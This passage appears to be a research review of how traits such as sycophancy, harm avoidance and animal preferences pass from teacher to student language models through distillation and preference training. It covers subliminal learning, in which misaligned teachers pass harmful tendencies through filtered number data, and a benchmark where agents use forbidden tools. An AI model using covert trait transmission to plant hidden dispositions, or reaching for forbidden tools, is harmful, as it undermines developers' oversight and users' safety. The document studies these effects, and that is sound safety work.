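| Qwen3-14B (5.3) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 36.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 28.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-4B (6.7) | 29.8 | – |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3) | Qwen3-4B (6.7) | 24.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-14B (5.3) | 15.8 | – |
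| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2) | 22.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9) | Llama-3.2-3B (26.3) | 13.8 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2) | 21.9 | – |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | 11.9 | 17.9 |

The unit of observation is one student with its two teachers. The regressor is ln(s_C / s_R), the natural logarithm of the preferred (or "chosen") teacher's rate divided by the rejected teacher's rate. Blank and colleagues report an R² of 0.76, meaning that the log ratio accounts for 76% of the variance among students, and a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.83. Refitting the line to the 16 students in the table gives

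student = 16.2 + 6.4 × ln(s_C / s_R)

with an R² of 0.77. Doubling the ratio adds 4.4 percentage points to the student's rate. When both teachers are equally sycophantic the logarithm is zero, and the line predicts 16.2%, a little above where the students started.

A shared base model can't explain this fit, because all the students started from the same base model and no teacher started from it. The result also shows that sycophancy can pass from Qwen teachers to an OLMo student, at least when the training data consist of contrasts.

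The high R² depends on a single teacher, though. Qwen3-0.6B almost never gives in, so the six students that had it as one of their teachers have by far the most extreme ratios. In every other pair, the teachers differ by less than a factor of 2.6. Without those six students, the coefficient hardly changes, at 6.2, but its standard error is 4.7 and R² drops to 0.18.

### Where the logarithm comes from

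The reason for using a log ratio is in the training objective. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what a student would become if DPO training reached its ideal end point. When one teacher, C, writes all the preferred answers and another, R, all the rejected ones, their result is

student(y) ∝ start(y) × [C(y) / R(y)]^(1/β)

Here y is a possible answer to a prompt, start(y) is its probability under the model before preference training, C(y) and R(y) are its probabilities under the two teachers, and β is a setting that restrains how far the student moves. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

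ln student(y) = ln start(y) + (1/β) × ln[C(y) / R(y)] + constant

Suppose β is 1 and one answer is four times as likely from the preferred teacher as from the rejected one, while a second answer is equally likely from both. The student's odds of giving the first answer over the second then quadruple, whether the teachers' probabilities for the first answer were 40% and 10% or 4% and 1%.

Blank and colleagues replace C(y)/R(y), which concerns a particular answer, with s_C/s_R, the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates. Calling this an approximation, as they do, is generous, because the formula covers only answers to the prompts in the training data, and hardly any of those prompts involve an objecting user. A student that follows the formula exactly could still do anything when a user objects. The algebra also suggests predicting the student's log-odds of giving in rather than its percentage.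 Using log-odds for both students and teachers again gives an R² of 0.76, so these data do not favor either version. Ratios do predict better than the difference between the two teachers' rates, which accounts for only 29% of the variance.

### Why 6.4 is not a heritability

The slope of 0.53 for Qwen's refusals was in points of the student's rate per point of the teacher's. The 6.4 here is per unit of a logarithm, so it can't be converted into a single slope. If the rejected teacher's rate stays the same, each extra point in the preferred teacher's rate adds about 6.4/s_C points to the student's. That is 1.3 points when the preferred teacher gives in 5% of the time, but only 0.14 when it gives in 45% of the time.

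An ordinary one-parent regression, which uses only the preferred teacher, explains almost none of the variation among students, with a slope of 0.09 and an R² below 0.02. For example, Qwen3-32B gives in to 13.6% of objections, but its students give in to 38.1%, 29.8% or 15.8%, depending on whether the rejected answers came from the 0.6B, 4B or 14B model.

The Price equation has a related difficulty. Its transmission term compares each student with its own teacher, and these students have two, one of which pushes them away from its own behavior. We can still nominate the preferred teacher as the parent and do the sums:

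- The nine teachers, counted once each, average 21.7%.
- The preferred teachers, counted once per student, average 17.5%.
- The 16 students average 17.1%.

Selection is then −4.2 points and transmission −0.4. The transmission term is close to zero because the differences between individual students and their preferred teachers, which range from −31 to +31 points, happen to cancel, not because the students copied faithfully. To forecast the term for the next batch of students, one would have to predict each student's rate from both of its teachers, subtract the preferred teacher's rate, and then average the differences. Substituting 6.4 for the slope b in the refusal calculation would give a meaningless result.

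### Swapping the labels

The best causal evidence in the study comes from reversing the labels. With Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B, the student's sycophancy rose from 12% to 35%. (Blank and colleagues give 35% in their main text and 38.1% in their appendix.) With Qwen3-0.6B preferred over Qwen3-32B, it fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both cases, and only the labels were swapped. The rise can't be due to the topics of the prompts, the presence of Qwen's text, or preference training in general, since all of these were also present when sycophancy fell.

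The table contains five more swaps, and in every one the two students differ, by between 6 and 36 points.

There is some reason to doubt the reversed student's result, because the student had learned to write like a very small model. Its accuracy on the whole MMLU exam fell from 56% to 39%, largely because its wordy replies often hit the length limit before naming an option. It also gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer, so it was much less steadfast than one would expect from the 0.6% figure.

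### Imitation passes on less

Blank and colleagues also trained a student simply to imitate the preferred answers in the full OLMo 3 preference data, with no rejected answers to contrast them with. Its sycophancy rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, compared with 31.6% for DPO on the same data, so imitation produced a little under half of the rise. Six other methods that use a contrast produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, between 32% and 45%. (The highest figure belongs to a student that often failed to give a readable answer at all.)

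So any slope depends on the training method and the amount of data as well as on the trait. Students trained on 10,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs gave in 14.3% of the time, those trained on 50,000 pairs 27.3%, and those trained on 100,000 pairs 33.0%. The regression line would probably have been much flatter if the students had been trained on 10,000 pairs.

The two kinds of training may even need different regressors. Geng and colleagues, who measured general ability instead of sycophancy, found that students that imitated a teacher improved in line with that teacher's quality. For students that learned from a contrast between two teachers, the gap between the teachers mattered most, up to a point, and the preferred teacher's own quality soon stopped mattering. If sycophancy behaves the same way, the ordinary one-teacher slope suits imitation and the log ratio suits contrasts. Testing this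 would require imitation students from all nine teachers, but Blank and colleagues trained only one imitation student, on a mixture of sources.

An earlier imitation experiment by Vir and Bhatnagar found much stronger transmission. Their GPT-2 students began as copies of a model trained to correct users' mistakes, but ended up about as sycophantic as their teacher, which scored over 90%. The teacher and students shared a base model, which may have helped. But the experiment scored replies by sentence similarity, which can easily miss the difference between endorsing a false statement and repeating it to correct it. It would be unwise to compare Vir and Bhatnagar's 94% with the 21.3% from MMLU.

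### A pool of teachers as a midparent

Most of the other half of OLMo 3's preference data has many teachers. GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 open models, so one student learned from all of them at once. To place this student on the plot, Blank and colleagues averaged the teachers' sycophancy rates, weighting each teacher by the number of answers it had contributed:

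effective rate = Σ n_i σ_i / Σ n_i

where σ_i is the sycophancy rate of model i and n_i is the number of pairs in which it wrote the preferred answer. A second average, over the rejected answers, works in the same way. The log of the ratio of these two averages then serves as the regressor. The student scored 21.1%, and Blank and colleagues report that it fits the trend of the single-teacher students.

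This resembles Galton's midparent, except that the weights are shares of the training data rather than equal, and there are two midparents, one for the student to approach and one to avoid. Averaging the rates, rather than their logarithms, agrees with the formula from Pan and colleagues, in which C(y) would be the probability that the whole mixture of preferred teachers gives answer y. The average assumes that every answer carries equal weight. A few teachers with a distinctive style might influence the student more than their share of the data, and the plot includes only one mixed student, which is too few to rule that out.

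Pooling tends to bring the two averages together, since no single very sycophantic model writes all the preferred answers. This may be why Tülu-3-8B, another open model, became less sycophantic during DPO, falling from 11.4% to 7.0%. Its preference data came entirely from a judged pool. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found the same fall with a different version of the test in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. When Blank and colleagues replaced the pool's answers with contrasting answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the student reached 27.0%, so the effect also occurs outside OLMo 3. They could not place the official Tülu model on the regression line because its data do not record which model wrote which answer.

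### Is it sycophancy or size?

In most of these pairs the more sycophantic teacher is also the larger one, and larger models write better answers. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. So the students may be learning something that comes with size, such as a more capable or more accommodating style, and becoming sycophantic as a result. The teacher's size would then be a common cause of its own sycophancy and the student's, much as a shared home can make parents and children alike.

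Because both teachers in a pair come from one family, the contrast between them can't be a difference between Qwen's style and Llama's, and the family's general level of sycophancy largely cancels out of the ratio. But models within a family still differ in size. The label swap doesn't separate the two explanations either, because it reverses every difference between the teachers at once.

The ratio of the teachers' parameter counts fits the data slightly better than the ratio of their sycophancy rates, with an R² of 0.82 rather than 0.77. Without the six students of Qwen3-0.6B, size accounts for 50% of the variance and sycophancy for 18%. When both ratios are in one regression, the coefficient for sycophancy drops from 6.4 to 2.8, with a standard error of 1.4. That standard error is probably too small, since the 16 students share only nine teachers.

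Two pairs of teachers are especially useful for separating size from sycophancy, because the smaller model in each is more sycophantic. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet preferring the 14B model produced a student that gave in 24.5% of the time, while preferring the 4B model produced one that gave in 6.6% of the time. Size predicts that result, and sycophancy does not. OLMo-2-7B gives in far more often than OLMo-2-32B, and preferring the 7B model produced the more sycophantic student, at 17.9% against 11.9%, as sycophancy would predict. Across all six swaps, size and sycophancy each predict the direction of five. The Qwen result is perhaps less damaging to the sycophancy explanation than it looks, because the teachers' rates are so close, but something other than those rates must have caused the 18-point gap between the students.

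The link between size and sycophancy does not always hold, either. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models by putting pressure in the question itself, and larger instruction-tuned models gave in less. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found that sycophancy fell with size when users stated an opinion. On tests like these, the nine teachers might have ranked differently, and the regression might have given quite different results.

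A better experiment would hold model size constant. One could tune copies of a single model to several levels of sycophancy, as Konig and colleagues did for refusal, then have each copy write the preferred answers and the same unmodified model write the rejected ones. If the students' sycophancy still tracked the log ratio, size could not be the reason.

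## Harm avoidance: the same teachers paired with different students

In the sycophancy experiment, the teachers differed in size as well as in sycophancy. Tang and Yen (2026) avoided this problem in *Imprinting* by tuning copies of one model in opposite directions, so the teachers had the same size and origin but differed in one disposition. They also trained three student models of different origin on each teacher's answers, which makes it possible to separate the teacher's influence from the student's own starting point.

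### The trait and the teachers

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts a model in charge of an operation and gives it two options, one of which meets the operation's goals but harms people. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times with faster routes that carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians, or keep its slower, safe routes. The harm avoidance score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks the harmless option. A companion score, control pragmatism, is the percentage of scenarios in which the model pursues its goal when the only harm is to cheap, replaceable objects.

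Tang and Yen used two open models as teachers, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They trained one copy of each to complete 22 first-person statements with harm-avoiding endings, and another copy to complete the same statements with harm-accepting endings. In one statement, a change carries a two percent chance of injury, and the speaker either holds the change until the risk is gone or treats two percent as low enough. The unmodified model was the third teacher in each family.

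This design addresses a doubt about the refusal experiment, that any strong disturbance of a teacher might have weakened its students' safety training. Here both altered teachers had the same kind of training on the same statements, so disturbance alone can't explain why their students moved in opposite directions. The precaution was justified, because in a pilot where the model agreed or disagreed with statements, neutral statements increased harm acceptance 59% as much as statements about the trait. After Tang and Yen changed the format, a control teacher trained on neutral pairs, such as metres against feet, did not differ significantly from the unmodified model.

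All the teachers then answered questions in science, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher had answered it correctly at least once, which left 6,943 questions for the Qwen teachers. The students of the three Qwen teachers therefore trained on correct answers to the same questions, and this data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

### Cross-fostering

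In cross-fostering, biologists take young animals from their genetic parents and have unrelated foster parents raise them. *How to separate genetic and environmental causes of similarity between relatives* (Kruuk and Hadfield, 2007) compares this method with others for telling the effects of shared genes from those of a shared home. Behavioral researchers use cross-fostering widely, according to *Cross-fostering as a means to study kin recognition* (Mateo and Holmes, 2004).

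*Genetic covariance between indices of body condition and immunocompetence* describes an experiment with zebra finches that followed the usual procedure. The researchers paired broods of about four chicks by hatching date and clutch size, then swapped two chicks between the broods in each pair. Siblings grew up in two different nests, and each nest held chicks from two families. If separated siblings still resemble each other, a shared nest can't be the reason.

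Doubling the share of variance associated with the nest of origin gives an estimate of heritability, because full siblings share half of their additive genetic effects. This is an upper estimate, since siblings also share whatever happened to them before the swap. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* used a pedigree to separate the additive genetic part from the rest. The rest made up 0% of the two parts' combined variance for aggression during handling, 20% for docility and 30% for breathing rate.

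For language models, the base model corresponds to the home, so training a Granite student on a Qwen teacher's answers removes the shared home. An experimenter can also train identical copies of one student on every teacher's text, which is impossible with birds because a chick can grow up in only one nest. Tang and Yen did this with Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. The table gives harm avoidance in percent.

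| Teacher | Teacher's score | Qwen2.5 student | Granite student | Ministral student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.3 | 24.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen, harm-accepting | 24.9 | 31.0 | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Qwen, unmodified | 50.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen, harm-avoiding | 56.3 | 58.7 | 51.5 | 34.2 |
| Mistral, harm-accepting | 21.2 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 10.4 |
| Mistral, unmodified | 36.8 | 26.6 | 31.0 | 11.3 |
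| Mistral, harm-avoiding | 48.0 | 44.3 | 30.7 | 16.4 |

Among the unmodified teachers, Qwen scores 14 points higher than Mistral, and the Qwen2.5 student of the Qwen teacher scores 34 points higher than the Ministral student of the Mistral teacher. In the crossed pairs, changing the teacher but not the student changes the score by 16 points on average, and changing the student but not the teacher changes it by 18. More than half of the 34-point gap therefore comes from the students' own starting points. If Tang and Yen had trained students only on teachers from the same developer, the slope would have been 2.5, and students would have seemed to exaggerate the difference between their teachers.

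### How much of the gap passes on

For each student model, the simplest measure of transmission is

share passed on = (student of harm-avoiding teacher − student of harm-accepting teacher) / (harm-avoiding teacher − harm-accepting teacher)

This is the slope of the line through two distillation pairs whose students start from the same base model. The shares below are new calculations from Tang and Yen's scores.

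| Teachers | Gap between teachers | Qwen2.5 students | Granite students | Ministral students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 31.4 | 27.7 (0.88) | 23.5 (0.75) | 15.2 (0.48) |
| Mistral | 26.8 | 13.6 (0.51) | 0.3 (0.01) | 6.0 (0.22) |

The highest shares are probably somewhat too high. Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students of the two altered Qwen teachers with two more random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. Over the three runs, the gap was 27.7, 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, and 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The first run happened to give the largest gap for both. Averaged over the three runs, the shares are 0.74 for Qwen2.5 and 0.62 for Granite. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often in every run, so chance affects the size of the effect here but not its direction.

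The shares also depend on the assumption that teachers and students took the test under the same prompt. The students were prompted to reason step by step before choosing. Tang and Yen say they used this prompt for their main ManagerBench evaluations, which presumably include the teachers' scores, but their table of teachers does not specify the prompt. If the teachers had answered directly, the shares could be badly off. Before any training, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 35% of cases when it reasoned first and 17% when it answered directly, while Granite avoided harm in 24% of cases when it reasoned first and 33% when it answered directly. Absolute scores do not carry over between studies, since Simhi and colleagues report 20.5% for Qwen3-32B, the same model that scored 50.6% in Tang and Yen's study.

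A straight line between the two altered teachers also ignores the unmodified one. The unmodified Qwen teacher is 82% of the way from the harm-accepting to the harm-avoiding teacher, but its Qwen2.5 student is only 52% of the way between the corresponding students. Measured from the unmodified teacher, the transfer ratio for Qwen2.5 is 0.57 on the harm-accepting side and 2.3 on the harm-avoiding side, where the student scores higher than its teacher. The second ratio is unreliable because its denominator is under six points. A least-squares line through all three Qwen teachers gives slopes of 0.79 for Qwen2.5, 0.72 for Granite and 0.41 for Ministral.

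Tang and Yen also mixed answers from the harm-accepting and unmodified Qwen teachers. An equal mixture corresponds to a midparent of 37.7%, halfway between the two teachers. If each teacher's influence were proportional to its share of the text, a student trained on this mixture would score halfway between the students trained on each teacher alone. Granite came close, scoring 38.2% against an expected 36.4%. But Qwen2.5 scored 47.4% against an expected 38.3%, slightly more than when it was trained only on the unmodified teacher's answers. Averaging teachers by their share of the text, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy, may therefore work for only some students.

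### Why the pairing matters

The Mistral teachers differ from each other almost as much as the Qwen teachers do, but their students differ far less. The three Granite students are practically identical. Among the Qwen2.5 students, the student of the harm-accepting teacher avoids harm more often than the student of the unmodified one, the reverse of their teachers. Each Mistral pairing has only one run, and in the repeated Qwen runs a student's score typically varied by about three points between seeds. That reversal and the six-point gap for Ministral could therefore both be partly chance, but chance alone is unlikely to have shrunk the Granite gap from about 20 points to nothing.

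A shared developer does not explain the pattern, since Ministral learned less from the Mistral teachers, which come from the same company, than from the Qwen teachers. Sharing a base model with the teacher is a closer relationship, and it strengthens some kinds of transmission considerably. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Perhaps the tuning changed how the Mistral teachers choose in dilemmas but had little effect on how they explain physics.

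In other experiments across model families, transmission also depended on more than the teacher's score. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), preferences for animals and plants passed from a Qwen teacher to students of another family more weakly and less regularly than within a family. But when a system prompt gave the Qwen teacher a false identity, such as GPT, a student from Google's Gemma family ranked that identity first. This held for all five identities, although the training text never named them.

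*Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) used a Qwen teacher that had learned to favor gambles and sometimes to rationalize its choices. The tendency passed to Qwen students and also across families, to Gemma and Llama students. The study compared only one altered teacher with its original, so it can't show whether the relation between teacher and student is linear.

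### What the answers carry

Tang and Yen identified the positions in the two altered Qwen teachers' answers where the teachers would have chosen different next tokens after the same text. These made up only about 2% of positions and were mostly ordinary words, punctuation and formatting. Leaving them out of training cut the gap between Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points and between Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of other positions reduced neither gap much. These few positions therefore account for much of the trait's transmission, but not all of it.

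Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the trait either. Granite students still differed by 22 points when Qwen2.5 rewrote the teachers' answers, by 15 when Ministral did, and by 7 when an untrained copy of Granite did. The rewriter sometimes shifted all the students as well. For example, after Ministral rewrote the answers, every Qwen2.5 student avoided harm less often than before training. The rewriter is in effect a second teacher, and a regression on the original teacher alone would include the rewriter's influence in the intercept.

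In on-policy distillation, where the Qwen teachers only scored the students' own answers, students of the harm-avoiding teacher again showed more harm avoidance than students of the harm-accepting teacher in every run. The gap averaged 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.0 for Granite over three runs, or 0.24 and 0.29 times the gap between the teachers. For Qwen2.5, nearly all of the gap came from the harm-accepting teacher, since the students of the other two teachers averaged 35.8% and 35.5%. These results don't establish that scores transmit less of the trait than text does, because the two methods used different learning rates and amounts of training, and Tang and Yen tried only one configuration of the on-policy method.

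### No slope without differences between teachers

Tang and Yen also tested refusal, using two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The students' scores showed no consistent order by teacher, but this does not show that refusal fails to pass on, because the teachers themselves hardly differed. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% of requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%, a difference of one request in 200. On SORRY-Bench, the harm-avoiding teacher complied slightly more often, with 31.4% of requests compared with 30.7%.

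If we compute slopes from the HarmBench scores anyway, we get −3 for Qwen2.5, 3 for Granite and 19 for Ministral. The reason is plain from the standard error of a slope based on two teachers with one student each:

standard error = √2 × σ / D

where D is the gap between the teachers and σ is the standard deviation of a student's score from one training run to another. For harm avoidance, σ is about 3.2 points in Tang and Yen's repeated runs. With D = 31.4, the standard error is 0.14, small enough to tell a slope of 0.75 from zero. If refusal scores vary as much between runs, the half-point gap on HarmBench gives a standard error of 9. Even a perfectly inherited trait would be invisible under these conditions.

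Training changed the teachers' harm avoidance without noticeably changing their refusals, although the two traits are related. Their students then inherited the difference in harm avoidance. A developer who tested these teachers only with harmful requests would have found them almost interchangeable and missed that difference.

By contrast, the students did inherit their teachers' control pragmatism. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher scored 97.8% and the harm-avoiding one 87.0%. Qwen2.5 students reproduced 0.91 of this gap, and Granite students 1.02. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher were more reluctant both to hurt people and to damage objects, so they seem to have inherited a general caution about damage along with any particular concern for people.

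The evidence on tool use is less clear. PropensityBench tests whether an agent will resort to a forbidden tool when the permitted way of doing a task keeps failing. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it in 31% (Qwen2.5) and 75% (Granite) of the scenarios in which they used any tool, compared with 26% and 68% for students of the harm-avoiding teacher. But the two Qwen2.5 students differed greatly in how often they used any tool, and which Granite student had the higher rate depended on how the test scored unfinished scenarios. Tang and Yen report these results only for students, so there is no slope to compute.

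### A contrast is not a population

Tuning teachers to opposite extremes makes D large and the slope precise. *Estimation of heritability by regression using collateral relatives* notes that biologists can also compute the regression of offspring on parent from a selected set of parents. Unusually tall parents, however, are tall for the same variety of reasons as other tall people, while the altered Qwen teachers differ only because they were trained on opposite endings to 22 statements. Their slope therefore measures what happens to students after that particular change. A teacher that avoids harm for another reason, such as its developer's choice of web text, might leave more or less of a trace in its science answers.

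Tang and Yen constructed every contrast in the experiment except the one between the unmodified Qwen and Mistral teachers, which are 13.7 points apart. The gap between their students is 18.9 points for Qwen2.5 and 13.7 for both Granite and Ministral, or 1.4, 1.0 and 1.0 times the teachers' gap. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that the teachers' difference passed on completely. But Qwen and Mistral also differ in style, ability and many other ways, any of which could have affected the students' choices. The same problem limits forecasts of the transmission term, because a developer choosing among ten commercial teachers would be applying a slope measured on tuned copies to teachers that also differ in other ways.

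### After later training

Developers usually train a student further after distillation, which may weaken its resemblance to its teacher. Tang and Yen tested this with students of the unmodified and harm-accepting Qwen teachers, whose own scores are 25.7 points apart. They tried three kinds of further training: DPO (the preference training used in the sycophancy experiment) on 5,000 general safety comparisons, DPO on 5,000 comparisons written in the style of ManagerBench, and ordinary imitation of safety responses. The table shows harm avoidance for the student of the unmodified teacher, then for the student of the harm-accepting one, with the gap in brackets.

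| Later training | Qwen2.5 students | Granite students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6, 31.0 (14.6) | 44.7, 28.1 (16.6) |
| General DPO | 52.1, 39.3 (12.8) | 72.5, 65.5 (7.0) |
| ManagerBench-style DPO | 54.0, 38.9 (15.0) | 62.6, 55.0 (7.6) |
| Imitation of safety responses | 3.1, 3.5 (−0.4) | 7.6, 4.1 (3.5) |

Both kinds of DPO raised harm avoidance in all four students. Both also cut the gap between the two Granite students by more than half, but the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students barely changed, even when the comparisons targeted harm avoidance. After either kind of DPO, the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than the other Qwen2.5 student had before any DPO.

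Imitating safety responses nearly closed the gap because it lowered harm avoidance to under 8% in every student. With scores that close to zero, the students had little room to differ, whatever they had retained from their teachers. Imitation also made them comply with about 60% of HarmBench requests.

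## Animal preferences: what a shared base model does to the resemblance

Every student in the harm avoidance experiment had a different base model from its teacher, whereas in most laboratory experiments the two share one. Like a shared home in a heritability study, a shared base can be a confounder, making teacher and student alike without any transmission. It may also be a modifier, with students learning more from teachers built on their own base than from teachers built on a different one.

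Animal preferences are convenient for telling these effects apart. A one-sentence prompt is enough to give a teacher a favorite animal, most models barely favor that animal beforehand, and the preference can pass to a student through data that contain only numbers.

### How a shared base inflates the slope

Let g be the base model's trait score, t the amount by which tuning moves the teacher away from it, b the fraction of that movement that passes on, and e everything else that affects the student. If teacher and student start from the same base, then

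teacher = g + t

student = g + bt + e

Suppose that g, t and e are unrelated to one another. Across pairs built on several bases, the covariance of teachers' and students' scores is Var g + b Var t, and the variance of the teachers' scores is Var g + Var t. The slope is the first divided by the second:

pooled slope = (Var g + b Var t) / (Var g + Var t)

If b is 0.3 and the two variances are equal, the pooled slope is 1.3/2, or 0.65. If distillation passes on nothing, so that b is zero, the slope is still 0.5. The pooled slope exceeds b by (1 − b) times the share of the teachers' variance that comes from their bases, so the two are equal when all pairs share one base.

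Four invented pairs show the effect.

| Base model's score | Added by tuning | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 32 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | 72 |

A line through all four points has a slope of 0.65. But within each base, teachers that differ by 40 points have students that differ by 12, so the correct slope is 0.3. Two of the teachers score 60, and their students are 28 points apart only because their bases differ.

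Subtracting a control student's score also recovers 0.3. The controls here are the students of the two untuned teachers, and they score 20 and 60. The students of the tuned teachers each score 12 points higher than their controls, and the tuned teachers each score 40 points higher than their untuned versions. Both axes need the subtraction. If an experimenter corrects the students' scores but plots them against the teachers' raw scores, the slope is 0.15, because differences between the base models still spread out the teachers' scores but no longer spread out the students' scores.

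The slope is also 0.15 if each student starts from a base unrelated to its teacher's. Researchers could therefore measure a slope of 0.65 for pairs that share a base and 0.15 for pairs that do not. They might then wrongly conclude that sharing a base makes transmission four times as strong, even though b is 0.3 in both cases.

The inflated slope can still be useful for forecasting if new teachers and students resemble those in the sample. Suppose a developer picks teachers that score 10 points below the average. If each student starts from its own teacher's base, the students should score 6.5 points lower. If all the teachers and students share a single base, the students should score 3 points lower. If the teachers come from many bases but every student starts from the same one, the students should score 1.5 points lower.

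### Control students in practice

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. A student of a teacher with a favorite animal picked that animal 40.42% of the time, while the control student picked it 30.50% of the time. The teacher's preference therefore accounted for 9.92 points (95% confidence interval 7.83 to 12.08), and about three quarters of the student's score did not depend on it.

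The two students also need the same number of training examples, as in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, because more data may change the control's score too.

### Owls in number sequences

Subliminal learning got its name from an experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). They prompted a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that did not fit a strict number format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This student named owls as its favorite animal much more often than either the original model or a control student trained on numbers written without the owl prompt. The same happened with other animals and with trees. Students of misaligned teachers also gave more harmful answers, even after the researchers had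 removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raises the possibility that the filter missed something in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Alex Cloud replies there that even the model that wrote the numbers can't tell which of them go with a trait better than chance. A later replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, supports this. They trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

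The failure of preferences to pass between different models is also evidence against a leak. If the numbers contained a hidden reference to owls, any model should be able to learn the preference from them. But a GPT-4.1 nano student learned the preference from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers, while a Qwen2.5 student did not. Most pairings of different GPT models failed too. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model partway through its training).

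### The shared-initialization theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about. Scientific American compares a network to pushpins connected by strings, where pulling one string toward its position in the teacher's network drags other parts of the student along.

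A simplified case shows where the result comes from. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the common starting model into the teacher. On some piece of text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's own change, multiply the two together:

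d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. Changing the text changes J, but not the sign.

If the student starts from a different base model than the teacher, that difference is the main reason their outputs differ, and the student's weights also affect its outputs differently. The expression is then no longer a square, so the student is not guaranteed to move toward the teacher.

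The theorem gives no value for b because it covers one small training step and the weights as a whole, whereas a trait score measures one behavior after thousands of steps. Its argument also does not cover transmission between different base models, so it does not show that such transmission is impossible.

### Replications in open models

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the main experiments depended on, so replications have used models with public weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, found a weaker one in Google's Gemma-3-4B, and found almost none in Ministral-8B. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transmission from prompted teachers in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists earlier successes with GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

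How well a preference passes to a student varies as much by trait as by model. Donald Trump made up 0.06% of a Qwen control student's answers and 78% of the answers from the student of a Trump-loving teacher. Yet students of elephant-, dog- and tiger-loving Qwen teachers named those animals less often than the control student did. Scoring may explain part of this, because only about half of the Qwen students' answers to the animal questions properly named an animal, compared with 99% of the controls' answers. A student may also pick up a preference for something similar to what its teacher loves. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data*, teachers that loved one of the big cats tended to produce students that favored lions when there were few training examples. The intended animal gained more than any alternative for 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, and for 14 of 16 with 40,000.

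Many failures depend on the training recipe. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained Qwen students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student that could adjust all its weights named cats 3% of the time, while one that could adjust only the smallest possible set of added weights named them 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats. So b depends on the recipe even when the teacher and base model stay the same, as the slope did for sycophancy.

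*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why the base model matters. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers learns to shift its own activity in that direction. If the student is a copy of the same model, the direction still represents cats, but in a different model it may not. When the researchers shifted the open model OLMo-3-7B in its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written.

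The account also seemed to explain which preferences students pick up. The researchers applied the directions for 16 animals to Qwen by hand. Those for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and Qwen's students also failed to pick up preferences for these four animals. However, Feng and colleagues later got preferences for rabbits and frogs to pass on strongly by using the smallest set of added weights and a carefully chosen learning rate.

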